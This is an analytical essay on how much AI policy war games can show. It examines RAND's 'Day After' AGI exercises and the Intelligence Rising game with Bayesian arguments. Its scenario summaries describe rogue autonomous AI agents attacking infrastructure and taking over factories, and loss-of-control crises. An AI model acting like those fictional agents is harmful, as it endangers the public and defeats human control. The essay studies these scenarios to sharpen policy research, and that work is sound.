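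Finally, players show how people like them decide. If eight out of ten people who play Apex's chief executive break a promise that nobody can verify, the designers have learned how such players tend to act in that position. To conclude anything about real chief executives, they must also argue that the players resemble them in the ways that matter. Levine's complaint about "ersatz people" applies most strongly to this step. Some of Schelling's own experiments drew a similar complaint. According to *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, his subjects were so culturally alike that he had built into the experiments the one thing he needed to demonstrate.

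A claim about how people decide also needs many runs, because a single player may be unusual. In *What Can You Learn from a Game?* (1996), Edward Parson, a Harvard professor who developed a simulation of how countries would implement a climate agreement, considered four uses for such games: running experiments, instructing decision-makers, prompting creative ideas, and combining different people's knowledge. A Horse of Peas reports that Parson found simulation games unsuitable for most experiments, mainly because researchers can't easily repeat them under controlled conditions. Perla and McGrady, who are much keener on gaming, add that it is hard to record what happened, and why, in enough detail to learn from it.

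The designers can learn from one event in any of these ways, and they may not know which applies. The player who broke Apex's promise may know from her own job that investors would never tolerate a slowdown. Or the rules may have had no penalty for cheating, which the designers had not noticed. Or she may have done what most people would do if no inspector were watching. The designers would check the first explanation with other executives, the second by reading their own rules, and the third by running the game with more players.

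### How far a result should change anyone's mind

Robert Rubel, who ran the war gaming department at the US Naval War College, thought that gamers had no agreed way of telling good results from bad ones. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) treats gaming as a research method, whatever its other uses, that can produce valid knowledge but also "valid-looking garbage". Without accepted criteria for deciding whether a game is fatally flawed, Rubel argued, organisational politics often settles a prominent game's reputation, and people who have invested heavily in a game have little reason to criticise it. He did not claim that most games have such flaws. He wanted gaming to become a profession, with what A Horse of Peas describes as a guild.

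A guild would still need a criterion. The best candidate is to ask, as with the teacher's rigged lesson about secrecy, how likely the result would have been if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, puts this into numbers. If C is the claim and R is the result, then

P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / [P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C)]

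where P(C) is the probability of the claim before the game, P(C | R) is its probability once the result is known, and P(R | C) is the chance of getting that result if the claim is true.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a game's designers start with a 50% probability that real governments and companies would race each other to AGI. The game's rules reward speed, its briefing sheets dwell on how untrustworthy the other side is, and it usually ends in a race. With this design, the chance of that result might be 0.9 if real actors would race and 0.8 if they would not. The designers' new probability is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, which is only three percentage points higher than before.

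Now suppose a different design makes cooperation a realistic option, so that the chance of the same result is 0.9 if real actors would race but only 0.3 if they would not. After that result, the probability that real actors would race is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. An observer could watch both games end the same way and see no difference between them, because the games differ in how likely that ending would be if real actors would not race, which can't be seen from a single play of each.

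The designers can't fix the weaker game by running it more often. A few runs are enough to establish that it usually ends in a race. More runs only confirm this, and the probability of the claim stays at about 53%. The reason is that the 0.8 describes the design, which is the same in every run. Even if real actors would hold back, there is an 80% chance that these rules and briefings push most groups into a race, and if they do, they push the thirtieth group as hard as the first. Treating the runs as independent evidence would wrongly raise the probability to about 76% after ten races in a row and about 97% after thirty.

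The weaker game would teach more if it usually ended in an agreement, even though its rules push players away from one. The chance of that result is 0.1 if real actors would race and 0.2 if they would not. Seeing it would therefore lower the probability that real actors would race from 50% to 33%, a much bigger change than three points. So designers should pay particular attention when players do something the game pushes them away from.

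A number like 0.8 can arise without dishonesty. Peter deLeon described one ordinary source of it in a 1973 paper for RAND, which A Horse of Peas also discusses. If a team is too "reticent or cautious", the people running the game can change its situation to give it reasons to act. This is reasonable, because a crisis game needs a crisis. But the crisis then happens even if the team would have avoided it. Bloomfield thought designers make the "controlling prediction" even earlier, when they decide what situation the players will face.

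The designers have to estimate these probabilities by imagining a world in which their claim is false and asking whether the same players, under the same rules, would have behaved differently. They can improve the estimate by changing the rules and playing again. Two people who disagree about what a game showed will often find that they disagree about how likely the players would have been to behave the same way if the claim were false, and they can then argue about that probability.

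Bayes' rule can only divide belief among possibilities that somebody has already written down, which supports Schelling's case for games. When the engineer mentions rented computing power, she adds a possibility that had no probability before because nobody had considered it. So Levine and Schelling were largely talking about different things. Levine doubted that a game could show how likely an outcome is, while Schelling valued games for producing outcomes that nobody had thought of, and a designer can accept both positions. Levine's worry still applies to the new possibility, because someone has to decide how likely it is, and the people who have just played through it are badly placed to do so.

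### Games and fictional evidence

Perla and McGrady think that a game affects people because it is a story they take part in. Unlike someone reading a novel, a player has to act on the story's facts and take responsibility for what follows, so she remembers the events more as she would a real experience. Their laboratory evidence for this is thin, and they say that one experiment on readers "doesn't prove much". They regard this effect on players as the main strength of gaming, because leaders who have been through a simulated disaster may cope better with a real one, even a quite different one. They also state that designers can use it to plant false beliefs.

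Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the general objection to learning from stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had noticed that people cite films such as *The Terminator* in discussions of AI almost as if they were precedents. But storytellers choose events because they make a good story, and they present one course of events in full detail, whereas an honest forecaster would assign probabilities to many. Viewers who think a robot revolt more likely after seeing the film have treated a scriptwriter's choices as observations. In Bayesian terms, the film would have had the same plot whether or not machines will ever revolt, so it should not change the probability at all.

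If a war game is just a story with a larger cast, Yudkowsky's objection applies to it too. The best reply is that a game has several authors who do not control one another. Perla and McGrady distinguish the "presented narrative", which the designers write, from the "constructed narrative", which the players add through what they say and decide. The objection holds in full for the presented narrative. When the facilitator announces that Apex's system has found a flaw in Arden's power grid, the announcement is no better as evidence about AI than a scene in a film. But a player with something to gain decided that Apex would break its promise. If people in her position tended to keep such promises, she would more likely have kept this one. Her choice can therefore carry information that the designers did not have.

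This reply works better when players have experience of the situation they are acting out. Most adults have long experience with promises that nobody can check, so designers can probably learn something from how players behave in the corridor. But nobody has been an AI system that is cleverer than its makers, or governed a country that has one. A player who has to act such a part may well fall back on the same films that Yudkowsky complained about. If the AI betrays everyone in the final turn, the designers should consider whether the player was copying *The Terminator*.

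Even pure fiction can be a reasonable place to start an inquiry. Perla and McGrady retell a story about President Bill Clinton, who read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a biological attack. It affected him more than anything he had learned about bioterrorism from official sources. He then asked intelligence experts to assess whether the book was credible. The White House also ran a war game on the subject in March 1998, and after a special cabinet meeting that April he asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. Whatever one thinks of the spending, he was right to have experts assess the novel. Designers can likewise take a move that surprises them to specialists who were not present when it was made.

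## The scenario and the questions fixed before play

Before a game begins, its designers decide what situation the players will face and what the notetakers will record, and both decisions limit what the game can show. RAND's "Day After" exercises on AGI illustrate this well because they put many different crises into the same format. By October 2025, RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who co-wrote two of the reports on the exercises.

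### Two hours and two turns

The format is much older than the current interest in AGI. Players face a disaster that has already begun, so that they think about what someone should have done the day before. RAND first used it to study nuclear proliferation. In 1995 it used the format for an exercise on information warfare, built around a fictional conflict between Iran and the United States. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs of the exercise between January and June of that year, which the researchers revised as they refined their ideas.

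The AGI version takes two hours and involves ten to sixteen players, who don't have to prepare. They act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a security crisis. Someone playing the Treasury secretary represents that department's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend what the president should do. In the second turn, they get another briefing, usually with worse news, and repeat these steps. They then look back at their first recommendation and, in some runs, discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

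The designers write both turns in advance, so the second briefing doesn't depend on what the players recommended in the first turn. By the UK handbook's definition, in which players' decisions shape events, a Day After exercise is hardly a war game at all. The fixed script does have an advantage, because every group faces the same crisis and the researchers can compare what the groups say about it. But the players never find out whether their plan would have worked. (RAND uses a separate game, the subject of RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), to study relations between states.)

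### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario about AI agents that nobody controls. In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the American government can't say who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

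Fifty people took part, between 11 and 14 in each run. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, while 11 of the 12 in the third were analysts, mostly junior ones. Any point that came up in all four runs therefore at least came up among quite different people.

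The researchers also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, to "sharpen the discussion". Smith and colleagues don't list the changes. RAND's researchers worked the same way in 1995. This is a sensible way to improve an exercise, but it makes agreement between the runs harder to interpret. If the first group argued about who was behind the attack, and the designers sharpened that part of the briefing, later groups would argue about it more.

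The main finding was that the government needs to be able to establish who carried out an attack. All four groups also worried about further attacks and doubted that the government could shut down robots and other machines on a large scale. After the second turn, all four wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, and a way to attack the AI. Their ideas for an attack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

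Only two groups discussed how the public would react, and their members disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Only one group noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to organise a response. That may be the most useful remark in the report, and engineers can work out which networks would still be safe.

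### Where the main finding came from

Players discussed attribution in all four runs, which is almost no evidence that it matters more than other needs, because the game's design made the subject hard to avoid. Players did not know who had attacked them, and the first decision on the designers' list for turn one was how to respond when several suspects were possible.

The players themselves supplied the reason the culprit mattered. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. These responses conflict, because a government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

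Whether attribution deserves more money depends partly on how often officials would otherwise respond to the wrong culprit and how much harm that mistake would do. Suppose the mistake does 100 units of harm. Perfect attribution prevents an average of 50 units per attack if officials would otherwise guess wrong half the time, but only 2 if the attacker is usually obvious and they would guess wrong one time in fifty. The players' reasoning about Taiwan suggests that the harm could be large. But the exercise can't show how uncertain officials would be after a real attack, because the designers created the players' uncertainty by leaving out the culprit.

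Another cyber war game had a similar result, according to a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). In its China and Russia scenarios, players held back from retaliating because they weren't sure who had attacked. Players in both games had to act without knowing the attacker, so the two results support each other less than they seem to.

### If the players had known the culprit

If the first briefing had stated that Chinese military hackers carried out the attack and that American intelligence was certain of it, attribution would not have been on the list of needs. Most of the argument about whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner would also have disappeared, but the fear of further attacks would have remained.

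The doubts about shutting machines down would also remain, because they don't depend on who the attacker is. The players didn't know whether the government could switch off only the riskiest systems, or whether it could coordinate a shutdown at all. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and how to reach the companies that made and ran them, including foreign companies, since many robots may be imported. Some players thought the off switch would have to be a physical part of the machine, because an attacker who controlled the software could disable any other kind.

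Even here the designers had some influence. In their scenario, the government is already considering whether to shut down digital systems, so they can learn little from the fact that every group discussed a shutdown. The players' reasons for doubting that a shutdown would work are better evidence.

The players also asked, on their own initiative, what they would do regardless of who was responsible. The "no-regret" options they identified included strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attack might have reached, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. These results don't depend on the scenario leaving the attacker unidentified, although they still depend on an attack of this kind.

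The designers can roughly separate findings that came from gaps in the briefing from those that came from gaps in real preparations by asking whether one added sentence could have removed the problem. They decided that the AI would not communicate, and the players then wanted a better understanding of a rogue AI's psychology. If the briefing had included a message from the AI with its demands, the players would have had to accept it, since nobody could know better. But if the briefing had stated that the government could switch off any infected robot within an hour, an official who had worked on the problem might have replied that this was false, and the designers would have learned something about the world.

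An intelligence officer might object in the same way to the sentence about Chinese hackers, because nobody would be certain so soon who was responsible. The designers would then learn from her experience that attribution is slow, which they couldn't have learned by leaving the culprit out.

Smith and colleagues plan a better test. In future runs, they may let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or change the scenario so that the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If groups that know the culprit soon agree on a response, not knowing was probably what held the others back. That explanation is probably wrong if they still spend the two hours arguing about shutdowns.

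### A crisis next year

The exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future. The Robot Insurgency runs began in spring 2025, and the attack in them is set sooner, in late 2025 or early 2026. Players assume that politics, technology and the country's weaknesses are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them.

RAND's researchers chose a short time frame because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to see what a crisis might look like soon. A short time frame also helps because officials know how their departments work now and can only guess how they will work in 2040.

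However, the time frame also helps produce the conclusion that the country isn't ready. Many players thought that present capabilities would be insufficient, but the designers had told them to assume roughly present weaknesses and had then chosen the size of the attack. By the second turn the agents had spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. That view easily leads to the conclusion that the government must prepare in advance. If the designers had let the agents reach only three data centres, the players might have thought that existing emergency plans were good enough.

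The one-week gap between turns also limits which remedies look useful. Nobody can negotiate a treaty or rebuild a power grid in a week, so players can discuss slow measures only as things someone should have done earlier.

### Questions that always produce a list

RAND's researchers wanted to learn three things from each run: which issues players were trying to settle, which capabilities they wished they had, and which "playbooks" they thought someone should write. A playbook is a plan for a particular kind of crisis, for example a plan to shut down vulnerable infrastructure without causing a disaster. The notetakers recorded what players asked for and any needs the discussion only implied.

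Players can hardly answer these questions with "no preparation needed". If a player says that the Department of Homeland Security could handle the attack with its existing plans, she hasn't named an unsettled issue, a missing capability or a missing playbook, so her remark doesn't answer any of the three questions. If a colleague then asks how the department would contact every robot manufacturer, the notetaker can record an issue, a capability and a playbook from that one question. Players in a well-prepared country would also produce a list, because people can always think of something that would help in a disaster.

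The list for Robot Insurgency has seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. Players could ask for both backups for finance, food and health care and new AI defences against cyberattack, without having to say which they would give up if money ran short. Giving each group a fixed budget would have made the answers more informative, as would asking which existing plans would have been adequate.

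Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that players ranked biological surveillance and early warning above every other capability in a scenario where an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The researchers can learn a little from this ranking, because the players could have put intelligence work or the monitoring of weapons programmes first. But the players had just spent two hours on a pandemic, so the ranking doesn't show that an early warning system for viruses should come before a way to shut down robots.

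RAND's researchers already thought the government was unprepared. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (May 2025), Jim Mitre, who directs the division responsible for the exercises, says he worries that the government is "not well prepared" for AGI. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* recommends that the government prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control. Mitre may well be right, but these questions would have produced a list of needs either way, so the list shouldn't make anyone much more confident that he is.

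### RAND's case for asking them

The researchers reasonably reply that they aren't trying to measure how ready the country is. Girven says "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues doubt that the government can deal with something as uncertain as AGI mainly through policies made in advance, and expect policy to develop through crises. They think officials can still work out beforehand what they would need. Games suit this work because people with different experience can discover which factors matter before anyone understands the whole problem.

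This is a good defence of starting with a disaster. A fire drill also assumes a fire, but it can reveal a real problem, such as a locked exit. The doubts about shutting down robots may be a discovery of this kind.

Players wanting a capability in a war game is not enough reason for the government to build it. Someone also has to estimate how likely the crisis is, what the measure would cost and what else the money could buy. Smith and colleagues mostly respect this limit. They offer "an initial view" of possible needs and describe the capabilities as ones that may be worth developing. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* goes beyond it by recommending measures that range from retraining workers to joint attribution with allies.

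Girven says the runs not only prepare people but also provide a growing body of evidence about how people reason when technology moves faster than they can follow. The value of that evidence depends heavily on whether the players were responding to their situation or to how the briefing was worded.

### What changed when the scenario changed

RAND's other scenarios give some idea of how much the briefing matters, because they keep the format and the three questions but change the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs in which the players know who is doing what. First they learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have AGI already and asks for government support.

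This time, players wanted ways to check technical claims, and the scenario consists largely of two technical claims they couldn't check. They also wanted to know whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Attribution is not among the main findings. Players' main need therefore changed with what the designers had left unknown, as one would expect if the briefing largely determined that need.

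Predd and colleagues also report disagreements among the players. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's, while those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players' definitions of AGI also affected how much time they thought the government had. All the players had heard the same briefing, so their differences must have come from the views and experience they brought or from how the discussion went. A report on how players disagreed can therefore be more informative than a list of needs they shared.

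The Societal Warfare games are a harder case. RAND researchers ran seven of them between June 2025 and April 2026, with former officials, law students, academics and RAND staff as players. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and fears about AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The designers had chosen China as the culprit before play, but slow attribution was again a problem. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and to choose a response in time for it to be useful.

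One explanation is that attribution is a general weakness, even in games that aren't designed as mysteries. Another is that this scenario made attribution hard by mixing real grievances with a foreign campaign and leaving the players to separate them. As in Robot Insurgency, the players had to work out who was behind events. The games would be better evidence if the designers had told some groups at the start that China was responsible.

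One Societal Warfare finding is more doubtful. Players concluded that the hostile messages worked because the targeted groups already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This could be true, but the game included no public to persuade. The designers wrote a campaign that exploited existing grievances, and the players explained why it succeeded. To find out why such messages work, researchers would have to show them to people who distrust the government and to people who don't.

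RAND's report on loss of control combines 26 games played from June 2025 to February 2026. They used five scenarios, including a cyber crisis and two energy scenarios set in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. A need that players identify in all five is less likely to result from the details of one plot. But in every scenario AI advances faster than governance, and the researchers again reported the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought "necessary". Changing the plot doesn't test an assumption that all the plots share, so if players in every game find that governments are behind, they are repeating what the designers told them.

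Adding up the games from different reports may also count some twice. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, from April 2025 to May 2026, and both reports include a scenario called Business and Civil Society. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from the same months as much of the loss-of-control series, which also had a European scenario. The three reports therefore cover at most 69 separate games.

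A scenario with a less dramatic opening can bring out problems that are harder to see in a sudden catastrophe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in the Day After format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials acted as cabinet members while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safety limits. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it, and the government lost the influence it had had over FlowGPT's developer.

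Several concerns that Shamir and colleagues report follow directly from this plot, such as the difficulty of acting against a company the state has funded and of controlling an open-weight model. But the officials also debated whether the attacks were a national crisis or just a bad period for the police and the cyber agencies, and they concluded that governments should agree in advance on what would count as a crisis. Players of Robot Insurgency had much less reason to debate this, because their first briefing reported 26 deaths.

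## The rules for technology, power and winning

RAND's designers influenced their results mainly through their briefings. Intelligence Rising leaves much more to its players, who can try almost any policy and whose decisions carry over from one turn to the next. Its designers influence results mainly through the rules, which determine how fast AI improves, what a team can do with its power and what counts as winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are unusually open about this influence. Their study of 43 games, published in *Futures* in 2025, includes a table that lists most of the patterns they noticed next to the relevant rules, which helps readers judge how much of each finding came from the players.

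### How the game works

The earliest games had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and actions, and the facilitator decided what happened. In late summer 2019 the designers spent five days at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, turning this into a structured game. They held a second workshop in February 2020, moved the game online during the pandemic and returned to playing in person in 2022. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the rules made games more consistent and let people with less expertise lead them. They also made the designers' assumptions easier to check, because the assumptions were written down instead of depending on one facilitator's picture of the world.

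The standard game has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn stands for two years. A game usually covers ten to fourteen years and takes about four hours.

In each turn the teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the moves together. Each team gets two policy actions per turn, which can be anything from a treaty offer to a naval blockade. The designers set this limit to make attention scarce. If the American team uses one action on an election and the other on Taiwan, it can't regulate AI companies until the next turn, two years later.

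Each team also divides its research capacity among projects, and it can keep both its research and its policy actions secret. In the 2019 rules, research capacity consisted of units of "talent", and a team rolled one die for each unit it put into a project. Later versions count researchers, data and computing power together.

The available projects come from a technology tree, a chart fixed in advance that shows the possible AI advances and what each one requires. The online version has two branches, one for language and models of the world and one for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. Basic research on one level unlocks the next, along with products such as tools that find software flaws automatically. The tree also includes safety projects. The fourth and highest level leads to radically transformative AI, which can be either an AGI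 that pursues goals on its own or a large collection of specialised AI services.

Each team has scores for soft power (its influence), hard power (its military strength), cyber power and budget. The facilitator uses these scores to decide whether a policy action succeeds, and the outcome can raise or lower the scores. New AI products can create "concerns", such as disinformation, which reduce global stability if nobody deals with them. Stability starts at 7 out of 10. A dice roll decides the American election every second turn, and the odds depend on conditions such as unemployment and foreign interference.

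Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses. A team can win by accumulating power, but games more often end when somebody deploys radically transformative AI. A dice roll then determines whether the system is safe. The ending typically still depends on a roll even when all the teams have kept an agreement to go slowly until they are confident of safety.

### What three facilitators remembered

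Three of the designers, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, led the 43 games, and the study is based on what they remembered. The team encouraged them to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured. They did this for 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

Alexander Saeri, the study's fourth author, had not led any of the games. He gave each facilitator the forms from the games they had led, and the facilitators separately listed lessons for policymakers, recurring storylines and changes in their own views. They then met and sorted their answers into groups on a virtual board. The recurring storylines fell into twelve groups containing 25 patterns.

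Writing the lists separately was a sensible precaution, although the three facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years and acknowledge that their recollections are not independent. A bigger problem is that the study mostly describes frequencies with phrases such as "in most games" or "in quite a few games", so a reader can't tell whether something happened twelve times or thirty. The form may also have influenced what the facilitators remembered. It had questions about agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for talent, and all of these appear among the twelve groups. They may have been common, but people also more easily notice and recall events they know they will have to report.

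The table gives a relevant rule or game component for 22 of the 25 patterns. Some of these make the pattern almost unavoidable, while others only make it easier or more tempting.

### What the rules nearly force

Elections often preoccupied the American team, and a change of president could disrupt its plans. A game covering ten to fourteen years has two or three elections. If each had a 50% chance of changing the party in power (a figure invented for illustration), at least one change would occur in 75% of games with two elections and about 88% of games with three. The Chinese team never faces an election roll, which partly explains why the facilitators report that China acted more consistently than the United States. The table lists no rule beside this pattern, but having elections for only one side is also a difference in the rules.

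The rule is realistic, since the United States holds presidential elections every four years and China does not, but the designers knew that before anyone played. The facilitators single out changes from a Democrat to a Republican as disruptive, which is more interesting because the election rule, as the table describes it, treats the parties the same. This result must have come from how players acted or how facilitators responded. Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpret the wide variation in how players portrayed Republican presidents as a sign of real uncertainty about what such a president would do. They also report that even American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties, so the variation may only show that the role was hard to play.

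Teams also competed for AI researchers and computing power throughout the games. Research capacity determines how much a team can discover, so a team that didn't try to get more of it would be playing badly. The rules also explain the finding that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI without stopping it. A blockade of Taiwan reduces a team's research capacity, but a team with fewer dice still succeeds some of the time. Finding out whether a real blockade would stop progress would require studying chip factories and stockpiles. The rules don't require anyone to fight over chips, though. In around a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team chose to invade Taiwan, largely to get its chip factories.

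The technology tree also guarantees that radically transformative AI is possible. No team can research for ten years and then find that the fourth level does not exist or is another forty years away.

### Several winners and one bad roll

Often, more than one team reaches radically transformative AI in the last turn. Each of those teams then rolls separately for safety, and if any of their systems is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone.

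Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being safe (again an invented figure). If only one team deploys, the ending is good 70% of the time. With two teams, both rolls have to succeed, so the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and with three it is 0.7³, or about 34%. Games with several winners would therefore end badly more often even if players were equally careful in every game. To get back to 70%, each of the three teams would need a system that was about 89% likely to be safe.

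Competition might also make each system less safe, which would be a finding about the players. Suppose two rivals rush and each has only a 50% chance of building a safe system. Both succeed 25% of the time, which is 45 percentage points below a single careful team's 70% chance of a good ending. The second roll accounts for 21 of those points and the players' haste for the other 24. A facilitator could separate these effects by recording each team's odds before it rolls. Reporting only that games with two winners went badly would combine them.

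The rule also assumes that a safe system can't protect people from an unsafe one. If one safe system out of two were enough, and each had a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 1 − 0.3², or 91%, so a second winner would make the world safer. Separate rolls also assume that the systems fail independently. But two companies that used the same safety methods might well succeed or fail together, which would bring the chance back to about 70%. Players can't learn from the game whether these assumptions are true, because the rules already fix them.

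The facilitator can also influence the number of winners. If one team makes a breakthrough in secret, the facilitator can introduce the same breakthrough as an independent discovery, which lets other teams catch up.

One of the study's main conclusions is that good outcomes almost always require coordination between competitors. This result depends heavily on the safety roll. If one unsafe system is enough to ruin the ending, every team that deploys has an interest in how careful the others are. The designers therefore made coordination important through the rules of the game, though it may be just as important in reality.

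### What the rules encourage

Espionage was widespread in the games, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Every team has a cyber power score and can act in secret. A team doing secret research often wins or loses depending on whether somebody hacks it. The rules don't require anyone to steal, but a player who sees a cyber power score next to her team's name will probably look for a way to use it.

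The early free-form games, which did not have these scores, are a rough comparison. Avin and colleagues list espionage, secret research and the poaching of AI talent among the topics that came up in at least one of those games. So players could think of espionage without a rule for it, although the scores may help explain why it later became so common.

The facilitators also noticed that building up hard power was often less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because armies grow in public, while teams can often build cyber power through private actions. The same may be true of real states, but in the game it results from what the rules and facilitators let teams hide.

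Companies tended to put off safety work. They spent most of their research capacity on unlocking more advanced AI, then hurried to finish the missing safety projects near the end or tried to get governments to share the cost. This is sensible under the rules, because safety projects compete for capacity with the basic research that unlocks the next level, and the safety roll comes only at deployment. A company that does its safety work early therefore risks falling behind. If the tree had required two safety projects before anyone could reach the fourth level, the same players would have done that work earlier and seemed more responsible.

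Incentives like these may also help explain why no team delayed deployment over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

The rules for winning can't be the whole reason that players raced, however, because the designers formalised the victory conditions only when they created the online version. In the small number of structured games before that, Avin and colleagues saw players put all the research capacity they could spare into more advanced technology in almost every game. They did so even when they did not know what the technology would be good for and earlier advances had proved dangerous. The players may have been acting as real companies would, or they may have been responding to the technology tree, which both versions had, since players tend to unlock whatever they can.

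In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying radically transformative AI. Last-minute negotiations usually failed, and teams often broke hastily drafted agreements in the closing minutes. The approaching end of the game may have contributed to this, because a player who starts a war in the last turn does not have to govern the country afterwards.

The facilitators instead think a government might attack because it sees a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence and feels justified in using force. If so, a real leader might also act as if there were no next turn. The designers could test the two explanations by telling players at the start that the game will continue for three turns after deployment. This should make attacks rarer if players launch them because the game is about to end, but not if they launch them because they fear losing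 their independence.

### What no rule explains

The Chinese government and company teams often behaved as a single team. They spent most of their turns at the same table and planned their actions together, although nobody had told them to and the facilitators had presented the teams as separate. The American government and companies could have done the same, and they often allied with each other, but the American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies did.

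The basic rules are the same for both countries' teams, so this difference probably came from players' beliefs about the two countries. Most players were from Europe or North America, so the pattern is better evidence of how people there imagine China than of how China works.

The designers may have influenced a finding even where the table lists no rule beside it. For example, the table lists none for the finding that complete nationalisation of AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West. But the example in the next column shows that facilitators made the American team pass extra checks, for instance to represent opposition in Congress.

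The finding that government players struggled to think of inventive policies is more informative. They could propose anything, and in at least 25 of the games most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. If many of these people had useful and original policies ready, the facilitators should have seen more. The short time and the two-action limit probably made players less creative, and the ready-made concerns encouraged them to respond to existing problems, but no rule prevented a government from thinking further ahead.

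### Slow governments and fast technology

Governments were usually slow and reactive. In the facilitators' example, global stability fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The slow government response is probably the finding that matters most to policymakers, and the designers' choices affect it more than almost any other finding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted early.

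They also made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, because they wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected.

An invented example shows how much the speed of AI progress matters. Suppose new AI products create four serious concerns every turn, and dealing with each one takes one policy action. The two governments have four actions between them and use two for trade, Taiwan and elections. Two concerns then go unanswered each turn, which leaves eight after four turns. If AI progressed half as fast, only two concerns would arise each turn, and the governments could deal with both without changing how they divide their actions.

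The games can't show that real governments will be too slow, because the designers chose the speed that the governments had to match. How governments used the actions they had is better evidence. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or trying to build radically transformative AI. In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other goals. The speed of the game did not decide what they paid attention to, although a slower game would have given them more time to correct these mistakes.

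The designers now think their accelerated timeline was closer to reality than their own estimates. If they are right, players were preparing for a more realistic world than the designers intended. But the designers' timeline would still be the reason governments fell so far behind.

Before they start, players also get a rather confident description of the game in its introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, which is that it will expose them to dynamics and decisions "representative of the future of AI tech development". At least in the early games, the designers gave their warning about the timeline in the debrief, after four hours in which everything had happened quickly.

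### The designers' case and the Axios report

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list many reasons to be cautious about their findings. The three facilitators helped design the game, led it and wrote the study, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They recruited new facilitators through their professional networks. They also say the game models some parts of the AI industry poorly. For example, start-ups were producing much of the most innovative AI, but in the game they appear only as sudden outside events.

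The designers value the game mainly for what players learn. Many players arrive with fairly confident beliefs about the future of AI and leave with a stronger sense of how uncertain it is. They can also discuss possibilities that might seem too speculative at work, and they see their plans fail because other teams had plans of their own. These are the designers' impressions from talking to players, which they intended to check with surveys and interviews. The designers would also like other groups to build their own games about AI and compare the results. That would probably teach them more than another 43 games of Intelligence Rising, because other groups would write different rules.

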